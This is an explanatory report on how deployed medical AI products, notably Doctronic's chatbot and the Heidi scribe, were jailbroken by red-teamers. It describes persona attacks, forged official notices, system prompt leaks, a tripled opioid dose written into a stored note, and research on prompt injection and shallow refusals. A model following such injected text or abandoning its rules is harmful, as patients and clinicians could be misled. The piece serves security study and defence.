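# How easily deployed medical AI systems are jailbroken, and why low attacker effort matters for risk

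## What is a jailbreak of a medical AI system, and who would attempt one?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to break its own rules. In medicine, those rules mostly limit what the system may advise and do. For instance, a health chatbot should not help someone plan an overdose, and a prescription service should not renew a drug that is not on its list. These systems run on language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Because language models take instructions in everyday language, a person can try to jailbreak one with little skill and no code. The potential harm depends on what the system is connected to and who is using it.

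### Three kinds of deployment

Most people encounter medical AI by asking a general chatbot about their health. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The January figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Since July, users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records so the chatbot can use their lab results and medication lists.

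Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* measures the same habit independently of the company's counts. It analyzes 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from the year up to June 2026, which 65,689 adults in the United States had agreed to share. Health and medicine was the largest subject, the main topic of about one conversation in ten overall and about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a lower figure, a little over 5%, but that is a share of messages worldwide, so the two figures do not conflict.

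A patient-facing medical service is a narrower product that a company builds for medicine and offers to patients for that purpose. Doctronic (2026), an American company, reported more than 300,000 weekly users in March. Its system also handles routine prescription renewals in a state pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The system can renew any of 191 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. The list includes psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injectables, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Much larger consumer services exist elsewhere. AQ, a health app from the Chinese company Ant Group, had passed 100 million total (not weekly) users by February, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *Ant Group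 Sees AI Payment and Health Apps Surpass 100 Million Users* (2026).

Clinicians use note-writing tools, or "AI scribes", which turn the conversation in a consultation into a draft of the medical note. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes paperwork as a major contributor to physicians' workload and burnout, which helps explain the tools' appeal. One such tool, Heidi, supports 2.8 million patient interactions a week, according to company figures reported in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026). Microsoft's Dragon Copilot documented more than 17 million encounters in a single quarter of 2025, or roughly 1.3 million a week, according to *Microsoft’s AI scribe tops 17M patient encounters* (Becker's Hospital Review).

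Those numbers count consultations, not users. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, a survey of American physicians, is a better guide to users. In 2026, 28% of respondents used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Patients normally type nothing into these tools, but what they say in the room becomes part of the model's input.

### The layers of a deployed system

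Companies build each of these products on a general language model, called the base model. Few medical companies train their own. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that most developers lack the computing power and data to do so, and adapt an existing model instead.

In safety training, the maker of a model trains it further so that it tends to refuse certain requests. This tendency is part of the model rather than a separate check. A medical product that uses the model inherits its refusals and any gaps in them.

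The deployer, meaning the company, hospital or health service that puts the system into use, also writes a system prompt. This hidden text sets out the model's role, which subjects it should cover or decline, and when it should send someone to a doctor. The model receives the system prompt as text, just as it receives the user's message. The prompt does not reliably stay hidden. Goh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which an attack spread over several messages raised the average success rate in exposing such text from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models. Those models are now old, but the advice Goh and colleagues draw from the result, to keep passwords and patient data out of system prompts, still holds.

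An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, typically for known attack patterns. An output filter checks the model's answer for harmful content or private information before the user sees it. Either filter can keep an answer from reaching the user even if the model would not refuse the request.

The outermost layer is the surrounding software, which stores what the model writes or acts on it. Drug Topics (2026) reported that in the Utah pilot, Doctronic's system verifies a patient's identity from photographs of old prescription labels and then sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy. Heidi's newest version, launched in October 2026, works across calendars, patient records, portals and email inboxes. It prepares drafts for a clinician to sign off, and a practice can schedule a saved task to run across all its patients. This layer determines how far a bad output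 spreads. A false sentence that might reach only one reader in a chat window can mislead every clinician who opens the patient's file if the software saves it there.

Any measure in these layers that is meant to stop harmful or forbidden output is a guardrail. Goh and colleagues recommend stacking several, so that the failure of one does not open the whole system:

- a login, with a limit on how often each user can send requests
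- screening of whatever goes into the model, including outside documents
- a gate that lets the model use only the tools and data its task requires
- approval by a clinician or administrator before any high-impact action, such as a change to a medical record

They say this framework still needs testing in real health services, and some products on the market may lack one or more of the four. Human approval in particular can be reduced or switched off. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, doctors review the system's work, but in the second the company plans to check only a 10% sample of cases. ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected medical records, but a user can turn off those requests by choosing to always allow access.

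### Jailbreak, prompt injection and ordinary mistake

Suppose a travel clinic runs a chatbot that answers questions about vaccinations and sun protection. The clinic does not want to advertise, so its system prompt forbids the chatbot from recommending any brand of sunscreen.

A traveller who gets a brand name from the chatbot by presenting the request as part of a story has jailbroken it. Goh and colleagues also list role-play, hypothetical questions, and obscure or unusual wording as common ways to disguise a request.

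Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. In direct injection, the user types the text. The traveller might write something that looks like a new order from the clinic, and the model might follow it. In indirect injection, someone else places the text in material that the model reads. A sunscreen manufacturer could hide an instruction in a web page that the chatbot consults, and the next traveller to ask about sunburn would get an advertisement and have no reason to be suspicious.

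Goh and colleagues treat jailbreaking and prompt injection as related but distinct. A jailbreak is a result, a broken rule, while prompt injection is a method that uses text the model takes for instructions. The sunscreen case shows why the two are easily confused. The traveller who gets a brand name by forging an order from the clinic has done both, while the one who gets it by asking for a story has jailbroken the model without prompt injection.

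A careful clinic will invite people to try all of this before its patients do. A red team is a group that attacks a system, with permission or for research, to find its faults. OpenAI runs red-team exercises on the safeguards around connected health data, and red-teamers have bypassed the rules of both Doctronic and Heidi. Their success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone else attempts one.

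The chatbot might also name a brand without being pushed to, or give the wrong interval between two vaccine doses. These are ordinary mistakes, and medical AI makes many of them. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison of two AI scribes with usual note-taking in outpatient visits, in which both tools produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Errors can also come from the data. OpenAI warns that a connected record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking, and an answer that relies on the old list can be wrong even if the model has followed every rule.

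It is important to distinguish attacks from mistakes because a check that finds one can miss the other. A deployer can estimate how often the system makes ordinary mistakes by reviewing a sample of everyday use. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, for example, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. That figure is useful for judging how the system handles typical requests, but it is little help in judging how the system handles a patient who is trying to get a renewal that the rules forbid, because such patients may be rare in the sample or missing from it.

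In data poisoning, someone plants false material in the text from which a model learns, long before a hospital installs the model. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. A clinician who read such a statement would see only a wrong answer, and could mistake the attack for an ordinary error. But poisoning requires access to the training material, which a person typing into a finished product does not have.

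### Attackers and victims

The person who jailbreaks a medical AI system is often also the victim, whereas writers on security usually picture an attacker who gains at someone else's expense. Some people who bypass these systems' guardrails mean no harm to anyone.

A distressed user may want something the system should withhold, such as a dangerous dose or help in hiding an eating disorder. Goh and colleagues describe how a user might present a request for unsafe medical advice as fictional or educational. In this case, the user making the request is also the person at risk. The usual computer security defences do little here because the user is authorised to use the system and nobody else's data leaks, so the guardrail has to protect the user from the answer they are requesting.

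A patient seeking a drug mainly wants the system to take an action rather than answer a question. The patient may want a renewal that the rules forbid, a larger dose, or a write-up that will persuade a doctor to prescribe. Most of the danger again falls on the patient, who may get a medicine that is unsuitable or interacts badly with another. Other people can also be harmed, because patients sell and share prescription drugs. Some deception of this sort is not a jailbreak. If a patient lies about a symptom, the model may follow all its rules and still make a bad decision based on false facts, as a human doctor might.

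A hurried clinician may want a diagnosis or a dose from a tool the hospital approved for writing notes, and can get one by rephrasing the request. The clinician would probably be surprised to hear this called an attack. *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 83% of clinicians surveyed had adopted AI before their workplace had a policy on it. The survey was run by Heidi's maker, which sells such tools, and using a tool before there is a policy is much less serious than defeating a guardrail, so the figure is at most a hint about how clinicians behave under pressure. The person harmed is the patient, who took no part in the exchange and may never learn of it.

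Someone may also manipulate a chatbot and then pass the conversation to another person, who asks sincere questions and gets distorted answers under the name of a service they trust. The motive could be cruelty, as with an abusive partner, or conviction, as with a relative who is sure that a certain remedy works. Either way, the harm falls on the second person rather than the attacker. Products that remember earlier conversations might prolong the effect where people share an account. Goh and colleagues advise deployers of patient-facing chatbots to keep a separate memory for each logged-in user, chiefly to prevent leaks of private information, and this would also help against this attack.

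An outsider can tamper with what the model reads without having an account. Goh and colleagues suggest that hidden instructions could enter a hospital's system in imported clinical notes or other outside documents. They cite demonstrations in which Greshake and colleagues compromised applications through web pages and emails, Qiu and colleagues used instructions in web pages to extract users' earlier conversations, and Clusmann and colleagues placed instructions in text and images that made models significantly less accurate at detecting malignant lesions. In a clinic, such an attack would harm patients with no connection to the attacker, and could do so even if the clinician used the system as the hospital intended.

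## What did red-teamers get two working medical products to do?

In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard published accounts of how it had jailbroken two medical products in everyday use. These were the note-writing tool Heidi and the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal. Mindgard grew out of Lancaster University and sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The makers of both products dispute what the results mean, but neither denies that its product can write the kind of text Mindgard published.

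Mindgard used its own test accounts and did not open real patients' records, request a prescription or affect a real consultation. The tests therefore show what the two systems would write, but not what a doctor or patient would have done with it.

### Doctronic and the Utah pilot

Doctronic runs a telehealth clinic across the United States. Patients talk to its chatbot first and can then book a video visit with one of the company's physicians. Before the visit, the chatbot writes the physician a SOAP note, a standard record of the patient's account, the findings, an assessment and a plan. Anyone can use this chatbot. Utah's prescription renewals run through a separate website that Doctronic built for them, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes.

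American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah waived the requirements that would have blocked Doctronic's system, under a state programme that temporarily relaxes regulations for companies while officials monitor the results. The agreement runs for 12 months (Deseret News, 2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, but has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

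The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, physicians approve each renewal before the system issues it. In the second, they review each renewal soon after it is issued. In the third, random sampling replaces full review. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary of the terms by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the threshold for independent prescribing at 250 physician-checked renewals in each class of drug. Patients pay $4 per renewal.

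In every phase, the system must check for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. It may not change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids.

Mindgard began testing Doctronic's public chatbot on 9 January, the month the pilot opened, and found serious faults the same day. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how testers used only ordinary text to impersonate a source with more authority than the user and to present invented official notices as real.

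The chatbot disclosed nine system prompts, about sixty pages in all. It repeated a false claim that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. It recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and gave a 25-step procedure for making the drug, though Mindgard says it lacks the expertise to judge whether the chemistry was right. The site closed conversations that turned harmful, but the testers could reopen them through an ordinary feature of the site and continue. This flaw was in the software around the model, so better safety training of the model would not have fixed it.

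The most medically serious result involved OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. After the testers supplied a fabricated notice, the chatbot used 30 milligrams every 12 hours as the standard starting dose. That is triple the typical level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. This dose then appeared in the SOAP note for an invented patient with chronic back pain. To a physician reading the note, it would have looked like the system's own recommendation, with no sign that the patient had influenced it.

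Doctronic also stores the note and adds it to the system prompt as medical history when the same user returns, so the tripled dose was still there in a later chat that nobody had manipulated. The forged notice did not carry over, so a filter checking the later chat for signs of an attack would have had little to find.

Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that such targets were "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". He is an experienced tester comparing them with his past jobs, and his company sells this kind of test. His remark is still informative, because one might expect products that handle medical decisions to be among the harder ones to break.

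### Heidi

Health New Zealand, the country's public health service, adopted the Australian product Heidi for emergency departments after a trial in which it cut the time staff spent writing. About 1,250 doctors and other frontline staff now use it there, according to Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*. Heidi's system prompt forbids it to suggest its own diagnosis, investigations or treatment.

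Mindgard tested Heidi on 3 February and again found a way past the rules on the first day. It used a persona attack, in which the model takes on a character that its normal rules do not bind. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* reports that the finished attack took three prompts, but does not give the number of failed attempts that came before it. Mindgard judged that "a technically savvy clinician" could plausibly do the same.

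In its new character, Heidi gave instructions for making methamphetamine and bombs, suggested eight ways to poison someone, and explained at length how a doctor might steal a patient's identity. These results drew the headlines, but Mindgard thought a different one was more likely to matter in practice. The testers invented a 58-year-old woman with tiredness, nausea and what she took for indigestion, who also had diabetes, high blood pressure and a father who had died of a heart attack. Heidi refused to diagnose her before the jailbreak but gave a diagnosis afterward.

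The comparison shows that the underlying model could produce a diagnosis all along and that written instructions prevented it from doing so. It does not show whether the diagnoses would be any good. Judging their quality would require many cases and a panel of physicians.

Mindgard gives two reasons why a clinician who wants a quick opinion might jailbreak the note-writing tool instead of opening a general chatbot. The patient's details are already in the tool, whereas using a chatbot means leaving the approved software and typing them in again. Clinicians may also trust an answer more when it comes from a product their hospital has approved, even though the hospital approved it only for writing notes. Both reasons are plausible, but Mindgard did not observe any clinicians and offers no evidence that staff in New Zealand have tried using the tool this way.

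### Disclosure and repair

Researchers who find a security fault normally tell the company privately and give it time to respond before publishing. Mindgard did this with both companies, which responded very differently. The dates below come from Mindgard's own timelines.

| | Doctronic | Heidi |
|---|---|---|
| Testing began and faults found | 9 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 |
| Mindgard asked how to report them | 23 January | 19 February |
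| Mindgard sent the details | 23 January | 23 February |
| Company's response | Support staff passed the details to an internal team; automated messages closed the request on 25 and 29 January | Security team called the finding relevant and gave Mindgard a test copy of the system on 23 February |
| Retest | None listed | Mindgard confirmed the fix on 1 March |
| Publication | 3 March | 18 March |

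Between the two automated messages, Mindgard told Doctronic that the faults remained and that it intended to publish. The researchers told Axios that the faults were still there at publication. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that the company takes security research seriously and regularly tests its own systems against attack. He did not announce a repair to the public chatbot, and Mindgard's timeline does not list one. Doctronic may have fixed the faults since then, but the public evidence does not establish that it has.

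Heidi first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports. Its security team asked for the details later the same day, though, and the process then went much as it should. There is good evidence that the repair worked, because the red-teamers who had broken the system tried again and failed.

Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, says the company had identified the problem and its fixes before Mindgard made contact. That may well be true, but the attack still worked on 3 February. The retest covered only the faults Mindgard had reported, and an attacker can make the same request in many other ways.

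### The companies' objections

Doctronic mainly objects that Mindgard tested the wrong system. Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, can renew only existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside databases. Separate software holds the list of permitted drugs, which the chatbot's output cannot alter. Pavelle said a researcher might get the chatbot to say it will prescribe something else, but "it's not actually doing it".

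If this description is accurate, it answers much of the worry about Utah, because getting a model to write a false sentence is different from getting a database to release a drug. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, conceded that his firm could not prove or disprove that another version of the chatbot existed. Its report therefore gives no direct evidence that anyone could get a forbidden renewal in Utah. Pavelle said the Utah version would reject the same attacks, but he did not cite an outside test of it.

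He was less definite about patients seeking improper doses of drugs on the list, and said he doubted that statins, which lower cholesterol, had much of a black market. But the list also includes psychiatric medicines, which patients could have stronger motives to obtain in larger amounts than a doctor intended.

Pavelle also said of the OxyContin note that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or a note, and that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it. Mindgard accepts that American doctors cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person, but replies that the same manipulation would work for any medicine. That is likely given how the attack works, though Mindgard's published examples do not include an ordinary prescription drug. For ordinary prescription drugs, Doctronic's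 defence depends on the physician, who receives the falsified note. The test did not measure whether doctors would notice the error.

Pavelle also stressed that Mindgard had produced unsafe text in a single session and had changed nothing for other users. The claim about other users is right, and Mindgard says it did not alter the underlying system. But the stored note carried the false dose into the same user's later sessions.

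Welsh objected on broader grounds, telling Green that what Mindgard found "is a known property of large language models" and not a weakness in Heidi's product. A user would have to manipulate the tool on purpose and then choose to act on its answer, as with any general chatbot. Nobody was harmed and no patient data leaked. He called Mindgard's report an overclaim and warned that sensational accounts make companies less willing to deal openly with researchers.

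Garraghan also blames the way language models work, and described the Doctronic result as an indictment of the entire industry. But a hospital choosing a note-writing tool still needs to know about a flaw that all such products share. Welsh's comparison with general chatbots is more convincing for the bomb and poison instructions than for diagnosis. A clinician with criminal intentions has no particular need for Heidi, and the harm would be much the same whichever chatbot supplied the text. General chatbots may offer a diagnosis freely, but Health New Zealand adopted Heidi on the understanding that it would not.

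Health New Zealand largely sided with the company. Sonny Taite, the agency's director of digital innovation and AI, called the fault a "minor issue that was entirely contained within the isolated test session". Taite said the test had not touched patient information or Health New Zealand's systems, and had shown the safeguards working as they should. That is a reasonable description of the barriers around patient data, but it is hard to apply to the rule against diagnosing, which failed after three prompts.

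### Why the reviews before launch did not settle the matter

Heidi had passed an official review before Health New Zealand rolled it out. The country's National Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group examined the product's privacy and security, which took 8 to 10 months according to Mindgard. The group endorsed Heidi and conditionally endorsed three other note-writing tools, according to conference slides by Prictor.

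Mindgard found in a day what this review had not found in most of a year, which it attributes to the two looking for different things. A governance review checks whether a product complies with the rules, has its safety documents in order and has an acceptable intended use, and clinicians, lawyers and policy specialists are well placed to judge that. A red team deliberately ignores the intended use. Mindgard says it does not accuse the reviewers of negligence. It recommends that review groups add attack testing and ask to see the system prompt, which would have shown the reviewers that the ban on diagnosis was a written instruction to the model.

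Mindgard's explanation fits what is known, but the company sells what it says was missing. It infers the explanation from how approval panels usually work and does not cite the advisory group's own records.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, by contrast, told MedCity News that it had known of such risks beforehand and had designed the layers of physician review and escalation with them in mind. Several medical professionals reviewed the Doctronic plan before launch and suggested many changes, many of which the state adopted. The office also welcomed independent red-teaming as a way to find cases that ordinary use does not reveal.

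On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, mainly because automatic renewal could miss side effects and drug interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, said that members had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused the next day, in a reply that did not mention Mindgard's test. Its officials argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

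The Office addressed the test separately, in a public update about three months into the pilot. It acknowledged that a red team had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", but concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the system and the reviewing physicians disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate.

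These results are encouraging for ordinary patients but, like the physicians' agreement rate, provide little evidence about deliberate manipulation. The incident record also comes from a period when a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so it cannot show how the system will perform once physicians review renewals afterwards instead. Much of the evidence comes from Doctronic, the company under test, which employs the reviewing physicians and analyses the disagreements itself, although it has to report to the state every month.

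In early July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state had added pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### When does a note-writing tool become a medical device?

Makers of note-writing tools generally sell them as administrative software, which avoids the approval process for medical devices. To keep that status, a tool must not make clinical suggestions. If it recommends a diagnosis, regulators may classify it as a medical device, like other diagnostic software, and the maker would then have to show that it is safe and performs as intended.

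Under guidance from Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), a tool that records, transcribes or summarises what people said in the consultation is not a medical device. A tool that suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations that the clinician did not mention probably is one. The TGA bases the decision on the product's intended purpose, which it judges from the maker's claims and from how a reasonable user would use the product given its design. Two tools with identical functions can therefore differ in status if one maker advertises that its summaries guide diagnosis, which makes that product a device.

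A device must be on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before anyone supplies it, unless it qualifies for an exemption. One exemption covers software that only supports a clinician's decision and shows how it reached each recommendation. If a tool is a device that is neither registered nor exempt, its maker must either stop supplying it until it is registered or remove the features that make it a device.

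Mindgard argues that anything a model does when jailbroken is something it could always do, so the diagnosis it got from Heidi through a jailbreak was an undisclosed feature, and New Zealand very likely misclassified the tool. This goes further than the Australian rules would support. If capability alone were the test, hardly any tool built on a language model could count as administrative, because almost any capable model can produce a diagnosis. A reasonable user also does not normally break a product's rules to use it.

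Under the same guidance, however, a general disclaimer that a product is not for diagnosis does not keep it out of regulation if its features suggest otherwise. Developers should also reduce the risk of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" through design or other protective measures before relying on warnings. A tired clinician asking a note-writing tool for an opinion is surely foreseeable. The jailbreak alone probably does not make Heidi a medical device, but it is relevant evidence on whether a system prompt instruction is enough protection.

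Other health authorities have been stricter. In June 2025 NHS England told the organisations under it to stop using note-writing tools that lacked medical registration, according to Prictor.

News reports on the jailbreak mentioned that the TGA was reviewing Heidi, but the review covered the whole industry and had begun before Mindgard's test. Tracey Duffy, who heads the regulator's product quality division, told a conference that by early August 2026 it had spent 12 months in discussions with suppliers. In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she described "scope creep", AI features that influence clinicians' decisions, and a lack of controls for monitoring foreseeable risks. She said the TGA was moving to take compliance action against suppliers whose tools worked as medical devices without approval.

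The results came out in October. The TGA identified around 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and then examined the 12 most widely used tools, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed more information, and two were unlikely to qualify. According to Yesil's *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (2026), no supplier had registered its product as a device. The TGA thought that many suppliers might not have considered the requirements before.

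Heidi was among the companies whose tools the TGA examined, but the reported results are totals that don't show how individual products were classified. Its chief executive, Thomas Kelly, told Information Age in 2025 that Heidi had no features that would make it a device, and that the company would engage with the regulator if it added any. In September, Heidi (2026) announced a version that handles a wider range of administrative tasks. The TGA counts a tool as a device if it orders follow-up tests without a clinician's confirmation. A clinician still signs off the new version's drafts, so it does not meet that criterion as long as the clinician actually reviews them before approving.

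## Why can ordinary sentences defeat a guardrail?

Heidi's head of security described Mindgard's finding as a known property of language models. Ordinary software can compensate for some causes of this property, better training may reduce others, and a few come from medicine itself.

### One stream of text

A language model reads a single sequence of text. Before each answer, the software around the model joins the deployer's system prompt, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and any documents it has fetched. It adds labels marking where each part begins, but the labels are part of the same sequence. The model then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the sequence and repeats.

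Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts language models with databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from what the user typed, so that the database never treats the user's text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. An NCSC official says in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be as preventable as SQL injection. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists current defences, such as training a model to prioritise genuine instructions over text that only looks like instructions. It describes them all as attempts to make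 models separate instructions from other text, which the underlying technology does not do.

Companies train models to rank what they read by its source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, the conversation history, and the output of tools such as an email inbox. A rule in the system prompt is therefore a request with extra weight. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give the user's request too much weight internally, so that an unsafe request overrides the rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that researchers can analyse jailbreaks, prompt injection and system prompt theft as failures of this ranking.

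Ordinary software can enforce a permission however a user words a request. Utah's list of renewable drugs is enforced this way, if Doctronic's account is right, whereas Heidi's ban on diagnosis was a sentence that other sentences could outweigh. Companies cannot move every rule into ordinary software, though. A program can easily check whether a drug is on a list, but to enforce a ban on diagnosis it would have to recognise a diagnosis in free text, which usually takes another language model with similar weaknesses.

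Documents are a further difficulty, because the same words can be information in one situation and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an email that a model fetches for a user, whose text may be plain content or an order to share confidential details, depending on the context. Medical letters contain a lot of such text. A specialist's request for a repeat blood test is content to a tool that summarises letters, but a tool that books tests may have to act on it. A filter that deleted everything resembling an instruction would make the letter useless.

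*Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025) describes a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. An attacker could have obtained a user's private information by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Armitage, a British GP, worries that a similar attack on an assistant used in general practice could expose a whole practice's records.

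### Training aims that compete

Safety training is supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests however they are worded. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why it often fails to.

Ordinary sentences can defeat a guardrail for two reasons. First, developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims agree most of the time, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would go against habits that the rest of the training rewarded. Second, a model acquires its abilities from an enormous range of text, while its safety training uses far fewer examples. The model may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse it.

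Wei and colleagues based attacks on these two explanations and tested them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' red-team tests. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use both explanations.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a more specific weakness. The researchers compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal typically opens with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from it. If an answer begins without a refusal, the safety training has much less influence on what comes next. Models became harder to break after the researchers trained them on examples in which an answer starts with harmful content and then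 turns into a refusal. Developers can therefore partly correct the weakness by changing how they train models.

Work from 2024 suggests that refusal is also narrow in that it depends heavily on one pattern in a model's internal numbers, called the refusal direction. When researchers removed that pattern from a model's weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts), the model no longer refused reliably. A patient typing into a chatbot cannot do this, since it requires access to the weights. But the finding helps explain how further training for some other purpose can damage refusals by accident. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on the 2024 work and proposes repairing such damage by copying the pattern back from the original model.

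Models' tendency to be helpful also affects medical accuracy. *When Helpfulness Backfires* used a set of 550 common drugs, each with its brand and generic names. Since both names refer to the same medicine, a request that treats them as different drugs makes no sense. The models did not reliably resist illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will object when a user asks for something false.

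### No way to check who is speaking

A chatbot usually has only the text it is given, so it can't verify a claim the way a pharmacist can by ringing the surgery back when a caller claims to be a doctor. Doctronic's chatbot, for example, accepted official notices that Mindgard had invented.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) investigates how models tell speakers apart. The researchers wrapped copies of the same ordinary text in each of five role labels, such as the one that marks a user's message. They then trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the label. Because the text was the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers tested text whose style conflicted with its label, the style dominated. Text written in the style of a more trusted speaker registered inside the model as coming from that speaker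 and gained that speaker's privileges.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested a related weakness in a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*. They wanted to know how often models accept false medical claims, and whether the wording of a claim makes a difference. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a release from the lead researchers' institution, they used three kinds of material:

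- real hospital discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added
- common health myths collected from Reddit
- 300 short clinical cases that physicians had written and validated

One altered summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. The researchers presented each claim neutrally, then with each of ten kinds of faulty argument. Science-Based Medicine, the source of the rates below, reports 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models, but Mount Sinai's release mentions only nine, with more than a million prompts.

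| Condition or model | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 32% |
| Claim attributed to a senior doctor | 35% |
| Warning of a chain of worsening consequences | 34% |
| Language of discharge summaries | 46% |
| Informal language of health forums | 9% |
| GPT-4o, overall | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model | up to 64% |

Attributing a claim to a senior doctor raised acceptance by three percentage points, and most of the other faulty arguments lowered it, so the figures only weakly support the news reports' emphasis on models deferring to doctors. The gap in acceptance between clinical and informal language is much larger. Science-Based Medicine attributes it to phrasing the same claims in two styles, but Mount Sinai's account of the material suggests that the claims also differed. A model's training data probably included many corrections of a popular health myth and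 none of a recommendation that the researchers made up, so some of the gap may come from content rather than style.

The test was easier than real use in one respect. The researchers asked each model whether a recommendation was correct, whereas a tool that summarises a hospital record normally isn't asked to look for errors. But the models could only accept or reject a claim, not express doubt, and some of them, including GPT-4o, are now old. The study is good evidence that false statements in clinical records can get past a model, but the percentages may not hold for current products.

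Omar told Live Science that language models "don't fail the way doctors fail", because an unsure doctor will hedge or order another test. This matters especially for note-writing tools, because they normally read and write clinical language, and a colleague who opens the record has little reason to suspect a confident sentence.

A model cannot check the deployer's credentials either. In *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models*, researchers used system-level instructions, the kind a deployer writes, to turn general models into chatbots that covertly gave out health disinformation, such as the claim that garlic can replace antibiotics. Training a model to obey the system prompt more strictly protects patients from manipulative users, but does not by itself protect them from a dishonest deployer.

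Ordinary software can supply some of the missing checks. A hospital login can confirm that the user is a nurse, and a search of a regulator's database can show whether a notice exists, but neither can show why the nurse is asking.

### Why harmful medical requests are hard to recognise

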